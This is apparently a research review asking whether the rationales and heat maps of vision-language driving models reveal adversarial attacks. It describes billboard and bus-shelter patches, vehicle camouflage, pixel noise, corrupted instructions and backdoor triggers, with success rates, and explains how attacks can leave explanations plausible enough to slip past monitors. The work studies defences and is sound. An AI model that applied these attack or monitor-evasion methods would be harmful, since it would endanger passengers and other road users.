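# Whether explainability methods can reveal adversarial manipulation in vision-language driving models

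## Driving models that explain themselves, and how they are attacked

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Since about 2023, university groups and companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA and the car maker Xiaomi, have adapted such models to driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that also outputs actions. In a car, the action is a trajectory, a planned series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Many of these models also write a rationale, one or more sentences about the scene and the manoeuvre, which researchers also call reasoning or chain of thought. Developers offer the rationale, along with heat maps of the image regions that influenced the output, as a way for people to see why the car acts as it does. It is much less clear whether either would reveal tampering with the input or the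 model.

In a hypothetical attack, a car approaches a lorry that has stopped in its lane. A roadside billboard carries a printed patch, a pattern the attacker has computed to push the driving model towards a wrong output whenever it appears in the camera image. Without the patch, the model writes that it will slow down for the stopped lorry and plans a trajectory that ends behind it. With the patch in view, the trajectory continues at full speed or swings towards the barrier. An engineer checking the log might find that the rationale mentions the billboard, omits the lorry, or repeats word for word that the car is slowing for a stopped lorry. The heat map might highlight the billboard or stay on the lorry. Only some of these combinations would expose the attack, and finding out which ones occur requires experiments.

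Researchers have studied both parts of this scene. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) put patches on billboards and bus shelters in CARLA, a driving simulator. On their highway, the billboard came into view at about 80 metres, which a car travelling at 85 km/h covers in about 3.4 seconds. A similar lorry appears in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), which quotes a rationale from NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 that gives a stopped truck on the left of the lane as the reason for nudging right.

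### From camera image to trajectory

*LMAD* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the usual VLM as three parts: a vision encoder that turns images into tokens, a tokenizer that does the same for text, and a language decoder that generates a response from both. A token is a unit of input or output, which the model represents as a vector of numbers. The encoder in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) divides a camera image of 448 by 280 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, computes a vector for each, and then halves the grid in both directions. This leaves 160 tokens per image, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Self-driving cars often carry six to ten cameras, so the count soon reaches the thousands, and designers work hard to reduce it.

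The image tokens enter the language model together with the car's recent motion and, in some set-ups, a navigation instruction such as "turn left". The model then generates its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Alpamayo-R1 takes images followed by motion history as input, then generates a rationale followed by a trajectory. The rationale is a single sentence that links a driving decision to its cause. The trajectory has 64 waypoints, ten per second, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA reports a 99-millisecond delay from input to output in road tests.

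Fernandez and colleagues list two of the three systems they attacked, Dolphins and LeapVAD, as producing only natural language. An attack on such a model changes a recommendation, for example from "brake" to "maintain speed", and there is no separate trajectory to compare it with.

### How the rationale reaches the planner

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) takes four frames from each of three forward-facing cameras and generates a rationale followed by action tokens in a single sequence. The action tokens come from a codebook of 2,048 short movements, each defined by distance forward, distance sideways and change in heading. In the lorry scene, the sentence about the lorry is part of the context from which the model picks its first braking token. AutoVLA also has a fast mode, which replaces the rationale with a fixed phrase stating that no reasoning is needed. Training penalises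 long reasoning so that the model skips it in simple scenes, which leaves an inspector with no rationale to read on those frames.

In Alpamayo-R1, a second network, the action decoder, produces the trajectory. After the language model writes its rationale, the decoder takes in the model's stored internal state (the key-value cache) for the images, the motion history and the rationale. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which determine the waypoints.

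The connection is narrower in *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its language model first answers questions about the scene, its recent history and the right action, then produces a single planning token, which those answers can shape. A separate planner decodes a trajectory from that token and receives nothing else from the language model.

In other designs, the planner never receives the text. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their experiments for this reason, saying that its planning head does not take the rationale as input. However, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *OmniDrive*, present a language model that gives its trajectory as text, and Fu and colleagues describe it the same way. This disagreement may matter less than it seems. In a sample answer that Wang and colleagues print from their training data, the coordinates come before the justification, and a model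 that generates from left to right cannot base coordinates on a reason it has not yet written. LMAD is a clearer example. A conventional planner computes the path, and the language model receives it as part of its input, so the text describes a decision that another network has already made.

In *AutoMoT* (2026), the reasoning and action parts share attention layer by layer but can run at different frequencies, so a new trajectory could appear in the log beside an older rationale.

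In all of these designs, the image can influence the trajectory without going through the words, and a patch on a billboard could affect the trajectory this way. The architecture alone does not show how much the words affect the trajectory, but Manalu and colleagues found only a weak link between the two in most of the models they tested.

### What an attacker can change

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, made to cause a wrong output. The usual formula treats it as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, f the model, y the correct output and L a measure of error, for a VLA perhaps the average distance between the planned and the correct trajectory. The attacker looks for a change δ that will

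maximise L(f(x + δ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is the bound on that change. An attacker who wants a particular result, such as a swerve to the right, minimises the distance between the model's output and that result under the same bound.

Researchers often set ε to 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. With this bound, the attacker can change each number by at most 8, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136. A person would hardly notice the change, but an image of 448 by 280 pixels contains 376,320 such numbers, and the attacker can shift all of them at once, each in the direction that increases the error.

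Pixel noise of this kind requires control over the image after the camera has captured it, for example through compromised software between camera and model, which the attacker at the billboard does not have. A patch can use any colours that a printer or display can reproduce, but only inside a fixed area, and its pattern has to keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change. Fernandez and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the car's sensors or software and has to use existing advertising space, either by printing a poster or by taking over a digital display. Their bus-shelter panel took up only 5–7 per cent of the image width ten metres before a pedestrian crossing. The same share of Alpamayo-R1's 448-pixel image would be 22 to 31 pixels, roughly the width of a single image token. They tested the patches only in simulation, so the results don't show how well the patches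 would survive real printing and weather.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) leave the camera images unchanged and corrupt the model's text instruction by changing capitals, scrambling words or adding wrong characters. The attacker may not insert new commands, so the intended meaning stays the same. They chose these corruptions because speech recognition and in-car dialogue systems make similar errors without any attacker, and they report that such errors can alter both the model's rationale and its driving.

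An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training. An attacker who can add training examples, or who supplies the trained model, teaches the model to link a chosen trigger with a wrong action. The model then behaves normally on every test that lacks the trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a particular logo on the billboard, rather than an optimised pattern, so a reader of the rationale would have no reason to find it odd. Attackers could plant a backdoor in a driving model at several points. AutoVLA, for instance, starts from a publicly released VLM and learns its rationales from text that another model wrote.

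Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Teymoorianfard and colleagues define this strictly: the attacker cannot see the architecture, internal states or confidence scores. Fernandez and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which model the target car runs. The attacker instead prepares the patch on openly available models and hopes it works on the target, which it mostly did in their tests. White-box access is a plausible assumption for research systems. Manalu and colleagues ran all four of their models from released weights, and an attacker could download the same files, though a manufacturer's private model would be harder to obtain.

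### How each explanation is obtained

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its supposed influence on the output. Every method for drawing one requires the user to first choose a single number to explain. For the car near the lorry, this number could be the probability of the word "stop" or the sideways position of the last waypoint, and the two can give different maps of the same frame.

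The simplest method uses the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the chosen number, s, with respect to every pixel value, and the size of that derivative is the pixel's score. The score measures how much s would change if the pixel changed very slightly. A large lorry can dominate the decision but appear only faintly on the map, because small changes to its individual pixels barely affect s.

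Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a late layer of the vision encoder instead of the pixels. Such a layer consists of many channels, each a coarse grid of values Aₖ that respond to some visual feature. The method averages the derivative of s over each grid to get a weight αₖ for that channel, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

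It then enlarges the result to the size of the image, but the map can be no more detailed than the layer. On Alpamayo-R1's 16 by 10 grid, the distant billboard might fill one cell.

An attention map requires no derivatives. A transformer, the type of network behind all of these models, computes each new token from a mixture of information from earlier tokens. The attention weights, which add up to one, set the proportions of the mixture. Overlaying the weights for the image tokens on the picture gives a heat map. The analyst has to choose which layers and attention heads to include or average, and which output token to start from. The choice of token matters in Alpamayo-R1 because the action decoder has its own attention weights, so a map taken from the word "lorry" in the rationale does not show the weights behind the waypoints.

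A Shapley-value attribution borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are regions of the image. The analyst blanks out all of them, restores them one at a time, and notes how much s changes when each region returns. Since the change depends on what is already visible, the Shapley value φᵢ of region i is the average over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

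where S is the set of regions restored before i and v(S) is the value of s with only those regions visible. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is how far the path swings to the right. The swing is 0 metres with lorry and billboard both blanked out, 0.2 with the lorry alone, 1.0 with the billboard alone and 1.6 with both. The lorry adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4 metres; the billboard's is 1.2. The shares always add up to the total change, which neither gradients nor attention weights guarantee. The price is computation. An exact answer for 160 regions would require 2¹⁶⁰ runs of the model, so analysts sample a limited number of orders, and the result depends on what they put in place of a blanked region.

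The model produces its rationale during normal operation, so obtaining it requires no separate analysis. Its content depends on the examples from which the model learned to write rationales. For AutoVLA, Zhou and colleagues had a much larger VLM write about 45,600 rationales for one driving dataset and 7,200 for another, and gave it the recorded driving action as a hint. NVIDIA's annotators first mark possible causes in the two seconds before a decision and only then look at the next six seconds to label the decision, which keeps future events out of the stated causes. GPT-5 produces most of the labels under a similar rule. In both projects, the rationales are reconstructions, by a human annotator or another model, of why a recorded driver acted. This step does not compare the rationales with the computation inside the model that learns from them. NVIDIA later adds a training stage that rewards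 agreement between rationale and trajectory, but the two can agree without one having caused the other.

Developers nonetheless present explanations as a safety benefit. *Alpamayo-R1* lists human-readable reasons for decisions among the advantages of reasoning in text, along with the potential for safety cross-checks and monitoring while the car drives. In *DriveBLIP2*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2025) call explainability essential for building drivers' trust. Their system writes explanations but does not plan trajectories. It uses a second network to mark the important objects in a video frame and steers the language model towards them. On a dataset of two-second clips from Tokyo, this raised BLEU, a score for word sequences shared with a reference text, from 0.44 to 0.51. The reference texts are human-annotated explanations, so the gain shows that the output became more plausible, or closer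 to what a human reader would accept. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reports what actually produced the car's action, is a separate property that a comparison with reference texts cannot measure.

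## The argument that an explanation would expose an attack

Researchers mostly claim that explanations help people understand a car's driving decisions. Ling and colleagues, for instance, expect theirs to help drivers follow those decisions in critical situations. Some researchers also expect an explanation to reveal that someone has interfered with the car.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) uses a real attack to argue that an explanation could expose manipulation. Researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign with a small black sticker, and a Tesla Model S read it as 85 mph, showed that number on its heads-up display and accelerated. In the paper's hypothetical version, the dashboard also shows a rationale, such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", which might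 let an alert passenger or backup driver understand what is happening and press an emergency stop. The paper also argues that a stored history of actions and explanations could help engineers find the fault afterwards.

The idea is older in image classification, where a model assigns a label to a picture. Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, built a detector that contrasts a classifier's label with an explanation of how it reached that label. Their starting point is that an adversarial image fools the network but looks almost unchanged to a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, describe a general belief that explanations make a system more secure because they involve people in its decisions. They show an ordinary attack whose heat map differs visibly from the clean image's, but their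 experiments led them to doubt the belief. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, raise similar doubts about VLMs. They write that people often treat explanations as a proxy for a model's reliability, and they argue against doing so.

### Five premises

None of these papers sets out the argument step by step, so this section reconstructs what would have to be true for an explanation to expose the attack from the billboard.

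1. The attack changes the explanation.
2. The change stands out from the variation that ordinary driving produces.
3. The explanation is faithful: it reports what in fact produced the trajectory.
4. The attacker cannot cheaply keep the explanation normal while making the trajectory wrong.
5. Someone, or some piece of software, can read the explanation and act on it in time.

Premises 1 and 2 are easily confused, but they require different comparisons. Let x be the clean camera frame, x + δ the attacked one, and E the explanation. Premise 1 requires E(x + δ) to differ from E(x), which a researcher with both frames can check. The car has only x + δ, so an onboard monitor has to compare E(x + δ) with explanations of other frames, taken on other roads in other weather. Premise 2 requires E(x + δ) to look unusual among them. A paper that shows a clean heat map next to an attacked one supports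 premise 1 but gives much less support to premise 2.

How much harder the attack becomes under premise 4 depends on how closely the model ties its explanation to its output. An attacker who wants a normal explanation as well as a changed trajectory has two targets instead of one. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers with full access to an image classifier and its explanation method could meet both targets. Sometimes the attacker may not have to target the explanation at all. Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted an attack on the trajectory as a success whatever happened to the rationale, and they still found large trajectory deviations with little change in the text.

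Premise 5 raises the question of who reads the explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanations by how soon they are needed, from milliseconds for a sudden obstacle to days or years for a review after the trip. They cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers reacted faster but took over less well with 4 seconds of warning than with 7. In the highway simulation by Fernandez and colleagues, the billboard was in view for about 3.4 seconds, and a passenger would spend part of that time reading the explanation.

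Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, take a stricter view. They consider explanations of no practical use when people cannot correct a decision in time, as with autonomous cars. In that setting, the attacker only has to make the output wrong. They do see a use for explanations when engineers debug or validate a driving model, even if passengers never see them. An explanation could then help identify an attack after a crash. That would be valuable, but it is a weaker claim than the one about the passenger and the emergency stop.

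### Explanation as reason and explanation as signal

In the road-sign example, the passenger reads "the speed limit is 85 mph," infers that this is why the car is accelerating, and decides that the reason is wrong. This is the inference version of the claim. It requires premise 3, because if the sentence had nothing to do with the acceleration, the passenger would have learned nothing about why the car sped up.

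In the signal version, nobody has to understand the explanation. A classifier receives the heat map or the rationale as a set of numbers and outputs a probability of attack. Let s be some feature of the explanation, such as how widely the heat spreads over the image. The feature is useful whenever

P(s | attack) > P(s | no attack)

and the inequality does not say why it holds. The map could be wrong about what drove the model and still change in a recognisable way under attack. Premise 3 drops out, and a correlation takes its place.

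Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a fictional system that shows how much the two versions can differ. It draws a heat map over the words of a text. When the model's answer is correct, the map highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with the map than without it, because they trust the nicer-looking explanations. But the maps are all unfaithful, because the highlighted words and marks played no special part in the answer. A detector for driving models could likewise work well using unfaithful maps, so good results would not show that its maps are faithful.

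Dropping premise 3 weakens the argument for new kinds of attack. A designer finds the correlation by comparing collected attacks with clean frames, so it holds for attacks like those in the collection. A faithful explanation would give some reason to expect a new kind of attack to show up too, because whatever moved the trajectory would have to appear in it. The correlation alone gives no such reason, and an attacker who learns of it can try to break it. The argument therefore depends more on premise 4.

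An alarm based on a model's explanations is also hard to interpret. Babadi and Karimipour found that small changes to an image could move the heat maps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, to irrelevant regions without changing the prediction. A detector that flagged such a frame in a car would be right about the tampering, but the planned path might still be safe, so the alarm alone would not be enough to decide whether to brake.

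### Faithful, plausible and stable

Jacovi and Goldberg say that faithfulness must be tested separately from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When test subjects rate a car's explanation as clear and sensible, they are rating its plausibility.

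A third property is stability, which means that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly and the output stays about the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often use stability to test faithfulness, assuming that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical frames for which the model plans the same trajectory.

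A toy controller shows that the assumption can fail. When an image's average brightness is below 128, the controller brakes if it detects a kerb reflector. Otherwise, it brakes if the crash barrier is grey. Suppose the scene has both a reflector and a grey barrier, and the average brightness rises from 127 to 129. No passenger would notice the change, and the controller brakes in both frames. An explanation based on the rule in use is completely faithful, but it is unstable because it switches from the reflector to the barrier. It is also implausible, since neither object is a good reason to brake.

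A text generator attached to the same controller and trained on explanations written by people might, in a scene with a lorry and a cyclist, write "braking for the lorry" in one frame and "braking for the cyclist" in the next. Both explanations are plausible, but they are unstable and have no connection to the rule that caused the braking. Jacovi and Goldberg give this kind of generator as their example of an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness. A heat map that highlighted the bottom left corner of every frame would be stable but neither plausible nor faithful.

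The corner map would also never reveal an attack, because it never changes. A monitor needs explanations that stay steady when the light changes or a wiper crosses the lens, but change when an attack alters the trajectory. Stability as defined above allows for this, because it only concerns cases where the output stays about the same. But testing stability on clean frames does not show that the explanation will change when it should.

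Average faithfulness can similarly mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space. Premise 3 depends on faithfulness in the region that contains attacked frames. A method could be faithful on nearly all recorded driving and still fail on attacked frames, and an attacker has an incentive to look for those failures.

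### Four outcomes for the lorry

Suppose the patch is in view, the lorry is still standing in the lane, and the model writes "Keep speed since the lane ahead is clear" and plans a path that continues at full speed. Suppose also that the patch has removed the lorry from the model's internal representation of the road, and the model drives on because it represents the lane as empty. The sentence is then perfectly faithful, so premise 3 fully holds. Premise 1 also holds, because without the patch the model would have written that it was slowing for the lorry.

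The log still gives nothing away. On a road that really is empty, the model would write the same sentence and plan the same path. For a reader who has only the log and is choosing between an attacked car behind a lorry and an ordinary car on an empty road, Bayes' rule gives

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(sentence | attacked, lorry) / P(sentence | empty road)

If the model writes the sentence in both situations, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Because empty roads are far more common than attacked billboards, the reader will rightly assume the road is empty. The change from "slowing" to "clear" was as large as it could be, but the result was one of the most ordinary sentences a driving model writes, so premise 2 fails.

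The explanation exposes the attack only if the reader knows from another source that there is a lorry. That source could be the view through the windscreen, a radar return or a second camera that the patch does not affect. In the road-sign example, the passenger can likewise object to "the speed limit is 85 mph" only by knowing the road or seeing that the sign reads 35, because the same sentence would be correct on a road with an 85 mph limit. The rationale still helps, because it turns a puzzling acceleration into a statement that someone can check. Earlier log entries can sometimes provide that check. If the model reported a stopped lorry before the billboard came into view and a clear lane afterwards, a monitor could flag the change, although the lorry may have driven off.

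The rationale might instead mention the lorry while the car drives on regardless. The log would then contain "Slow down for the stopped lorry" beside a trajectory that keeps a constant speed. The sentence is true of the scene but cannot be the reason for the trajectory, so premise 3 fails. This unfaithful explanation would still do more to expose the attack than the faithful one in the clear-lane case, because it contradicts the trajectory, and software could detect that contradiction without analysing the road scene.

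Whether a monitor could use such contradictions depends on how often they occur without an attack. Manalu and colleagues looked at 155 unattacked scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5 announced a move to the left or right, and in 84 of them the planned path ended on the other side. A monitor that flagged every such contradiction would have had a false alarm rate of 54 per cent on those scenes. This figure may somewhat overstate the problem, since a small move to the right on a left-hand bend could still end on the left. It also covers only steering, and contradictions about braking may be rarer. AutoVLA followed its announced direction far more often, so a check that is useless on one model might work on another. Vadillo and colleagues add that the explanation no longer conflicts with the output if it is vague enough to fit both the right output and the wrong one.

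A third possibility is that the heat map highlights the billboard while the car drives on. This is closest to what supporters of the claim have in mind, since an engineer who sees the heat map would look at the billboard and might notice a strange pattern. But if the hot spot were a logo that triggers a backdoor, the engineer would see only an advertisement. Vadillo and colleagues also repeat a common criticism of saliency maps, that they show which parts of an image matter but not how the model processes them. The hot spot alone would not show whether the billboard had hidden the lorry from the model or had only slightly influenced a decision that rested on something else.

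Such a map is harder to judge for a driving model than for a classifier. If a classifier labels a picture "bus" and the map highlights a dog, the mismatch is plain. But a path that continues at the same speed doesn't correspond to any particular object. The model should drive on when nothing is in the way, and since the map can't highlight an absence, it has to highlight something that is there, perhaps lane markings or the road surface, and sometimes a harmless billboard. This doesn't matter for the signal version as long as the map highlights attacked billboards more often or more strongly than ordinary ones. Whether it does has to be measured, because advertisers design ordinary billboards to catch the eye too.

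The argument is weakest when the rationale and the map both look normal and only the trajectory is wrong. For example, the rationale gives the stopped lorry as the reason for slowing, the map is centred on the lorry, and the path does slow down. Premise 1 fails in this case, so it cannot support either version of the claim. The explanation may even do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a reader believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. An engineer who sees that the rationale and the map are both sensible has a reason to stop looking for a problem.

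Even a small error of this kind can cause a collision. If a car travelling at 85 km/h starts braking 80 metres behind the stopped lorry, a steady deceleration of 4 metres per second squared stops it after about 70 metres. At 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 93 metres to stop, so it would hit the lorry at roughly 32 km/h. The explanation "Slow down for the stopped lorry" accurately describes both paths.

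## What attacks change: the rationale, the trajectory or both

Researchers have attacked driving models with roadside patches, painted vehicles, pixel noise and misspelled instructions. Most of these models only write text, so the experiments show fairly clearly that an attack can change what a model writes about a scene. They show much less about what happens to the text when an attack changes the planned path.

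### Patches that produce a believable description

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the billboard and the lorry, in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. With black-box access, they attacked the same three models as in their transfer study, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, and again put the patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, and the attacker tries to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drives along a highway with a concrete barrier on its right, and the attacker tries to make the model recommend turning right.

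The researchers took a frame every half second while the patch was in view and counted how often the model gave the unsafe recommendation. They also searched the model's scene descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "person" at the crosswalk, and "barrier" and "wall" on the highway.

| Model | Unsafe advice at the crosswalk | Text names the pedestrian, without and with patch | Unsafe advice on the highway | Text names the barrier, without and with patch |
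|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 92.3% → 21.2% | 79.2% | 88.5% → 47.9% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 89.7% → 34.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% → 58.3% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 94.6% → 48.2% | 81.7% | 87.4% → 52.1% |

Without a patch, the models gave inappropriate advice in only 4 to 6 per cent of frames. Premise 1, that the attack changes the explanation, clearly holds here. Fernandez and colleagues describe the new texts as coherent but false, so someone reading the log would still have little reason for suspicion. Dolphins, for example, fluently described a clear road and left out the pedestrian. The longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or about three to four seconds, so the log would not show constant reversals.

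At the crosswalk, the attackers searched for a patch that would make the model recommend accelerating "because the road is clear", so their target included a false reason as well as a dangerous action. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can make a model write. An attacker who targeted only the trajectory might cause the model to write something different, perhaps stranger.

The table also implies that some of the texts contradicted themselves. On the highway, LeapVAD gave the unsafe advice in 81.7 per cent of frames and named the barrier in 52.1 per cent. These add up to 133.8 per cent, so if both figures cover the same frames, it must have done both in at least 33.8 per cent of them. The minimum is 33.9 per cent for OmniDrive and 27.1 per cent for Dolphins. At the crosswalk, it is 16.6 per cent for LeapVAD, 6.6 per cent for OmniDrive and zero for Dolphins. A keyword search is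 crude and would count a sentence such as "there is no pedestrian" as naming one. Even so, the text seems to have mentioned a barrier and recommended turning towards it in perhaps a third of the highway frames, which a careful reader or a simple program might catch.

Fernandez and colleagues also compared each attacked description with the clean description of the same frame. BLEU, which scores shared word sequences, ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, and a measure of similarity in meaning ranged from 0.49 to 0.67, where identical texts score 1. These are large changes, but this comparison mainly supports premise 1.

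In the transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues tested each patch on the two models it was not designed for. At the crosswalk, the patches still produced the intended output in 64.7 to 79.4 per cent of frames, compared with 78.5 to 89.1 per cent on the models they were designed for. The researchers scored only the recommended action, so the study does not show how the patches affected the reasons the models gave. They estimated that 77 to 82 per cent of the vulnerability came from the vision encoder. If that is right, the language model often receives a false representation of the road and describes it accurately, much as it does when the patch removes the lorry from the model's representation.

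Some of the reported rates are inconsistent. For the crosswalk patch designed for OmniDrive, the transfer study reports a success rate of 84.4 per cent on that model, while the other study reports 71.8 per cent in nearly the same set-up. The transfer study defines its transfer rate as success on the new model divided by success on the original one. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, this is 72.1 / 71.7, or about 101 per cent, but the paper gives 85. These inconsistencies don't change the main result that a patch made for one model usually works on another, but they make small differences between the three models hard to trust.

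### How much does the text change without an attack?

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a useful control for premise 2, that the change stands out from ordinary variation. The attacker covers the whole body of another vehicle with a computed texture. Kong, Yu and colleagues rendered such vehicles in the CARLA simulator from 5 and 10 metres away and asked the driving model Dolphins about the images. The attack works mainly when the attacker has the model's weights.

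The computed texture succeeded in 78 per cent of tests on planning, 56 per cent on predicting what others would do, and 28 per cent on perceiving the scene. A random texture succeeded in none, but it still changed the wording of the model's output a good deal. On an average of three text-overlap scores, where the text for the unpainted car scores 1, the random texture scored 0.60 and the computed texture 0.41. A language model acting as judge gave the random texture 8.2 out of 10 and the computed texture 4.3.

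The judge separated this attack from harmless paint fairly well, and better than word overlap did. Neither measure worked well on FCA, an older camouflage that other researchers had designed against object detectors. FCA produced wrong planning answers in 26 per cent of tests, yet its overlap score was 0.57 and its judge score was 8.4, slightly better than the random texture's. A monitor that used only these averages could not distinguish paint that causes planning errors from harmless but unusual paint. The averages may hide a minority of badly altered answers, so a monitor that scored each answer separately could do better.

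Kong and colleagues' texture corrupted planning answers, which advise what to do, almost three times as often as perception answers, which describe the scene. If the tests used comparable images, Dolphins must in many cases have described the scene acceptably and then recommended the wrong manoeuvre.

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack on sequences of video frames instead of single images. The attacker changes the pixels of a driving video without access to the target model. On the BDD100K driving videos, the reported success rates were 71 per cent against Video-LLaVA, 84.2 per cent against Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2 per cent against Dolphins. On 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, they were 83, 96.5 and 47.1 per cent. Against Video-LLaVA on BDD100K, changes to individual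 frames alone succeeded in only 32.6 per cent of cases, so disturbing the relation between neighbouring frames made a large difference.

To measure the change in meaning, they used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

By this measure, "slow down" and "reduce speed" have a similarity of 0, although Bin Jahlan and colleagues give them as an example of two instructions with the same meaning. "The lane ahead is clear" and "the lane ahead is not clear" share five of six words and score 0.83. The measure can therefore count a paraphrase as a successful attack and fail to detect a reversal of meaning. The results show that the attack changed the text, but they show less clearly how often the new text was false or dangerous.

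### Attacks measured by how the vehicle moves

The first attacks on driving VLMs relied on knowledge of the model. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ADvLM, from 2024, as the first such attack designed for these models. In the paper's own attack, CAD, the attacker has no access to the target and prepares the image changes on other models. CAD limits the change in each pixel value to 0.1, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 of the 255 steps, or three times the common bound of 8.

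CAD lowered the quality of the models' answers. The average score over six kinds of question fell from 44.88 to 34.67 for Dolphins and from 53.55 to 46.32 for DriveLM, another driving VLM. DriveLM's accuracy stayed at 70 per cent, but its score for matching reference answers dropped by about half.

These scores give little indication of whether a reader would have noticed the errors. Wang and colleagues designed CAD to produce errors that are consistent from perception to planning. In their illustration, the model mistakes a red traffic light for green and therefore drives on. They also report logical inconsistencies in the attacked models' reasoning but do not count them. One of their defences searched the models' answers for extreme driving behaviour and replaced it with something safer, but this raised Dolphins' score only from 34.67 to 35.21. This is indirect evidence that most of the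 bad answers did not look extreme, although the safer replacements were not necessarily correct.

The tests in which the car moves used LMDrive, a model that controls a car in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.29 to 39.99 under attack. In one run, the car left its route to the left and hit a fence. These tests measured the driving and did not examine any text.

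The researchers also tested real vehicles, two small commercial robots called a JetBot and a LIMO, on a hand-built track. They stuck printed patches on a stop sign and on a second LIMO that served as an obstacle. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, and 2 of 18 with patches. The LIMO was unreliable even without patches, completing six of nine runs, but it completed none with them. This is good evidence that printed patches can work outside a simulator, at least at low speed and on simple routes.

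The robots' unusual design makes the missing text data especially unfortunate. Dolphins wrote a command, and a second language model converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. Any wrong movement caused by Dolphins therefore came from a written command that the researchers could have logged. Wang and colleagues give "Keep going straight" as a sample command. If Dolphins wrote that in front of the obstacle vehicle, the log would have contained the cause of the crash, even though the same command would be normal on an empty track.

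### ReasonBreak: a rationale and a trajectory from the same model

ReasonBreak (Teymoorianfard et al., May 2026) measured both the rationale and the trajectory in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5, the newer model, had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The attacker garbles only the text instruction.

The open-loop test used 195 recorded samples. The attacker could try up to 100 garbled versions of the instruction and succeeded if any worked. To score the rationale, the researchers had a language model split it into four parts. For "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", these are the object (the lead vehicle), its relation to the car (the distance), the implication (a risk of collision) and the plan (slow down). The language model rated how much each part differed from the rationale for the clean instruction.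 An attack on the trajectory succeeded if the trajectory's average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points of the planned and recorded paths, grew by more than 1 metre.

| What the attacker tried to change | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the rationale | 76.5% | 43.6% |
| Relation to the car | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| Implication | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| Plan stated in the rationale | 83.2% | 42.9% |
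| Rationale at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No rationale at all | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Trajectory | 33.6% | 11.5% |

These figures are upper bounds, because they come from trying 100 spellings and keeping the worst, which would not happen in a real car. Changing the overall meaning of Alpamayo 1's rationale took 9.4 tries on average, and changing its trajectory took 18.6. The open-loop score also does not subtract variation between repeated runs on the clean instruction, so some successes may be ordinary changes in wording.

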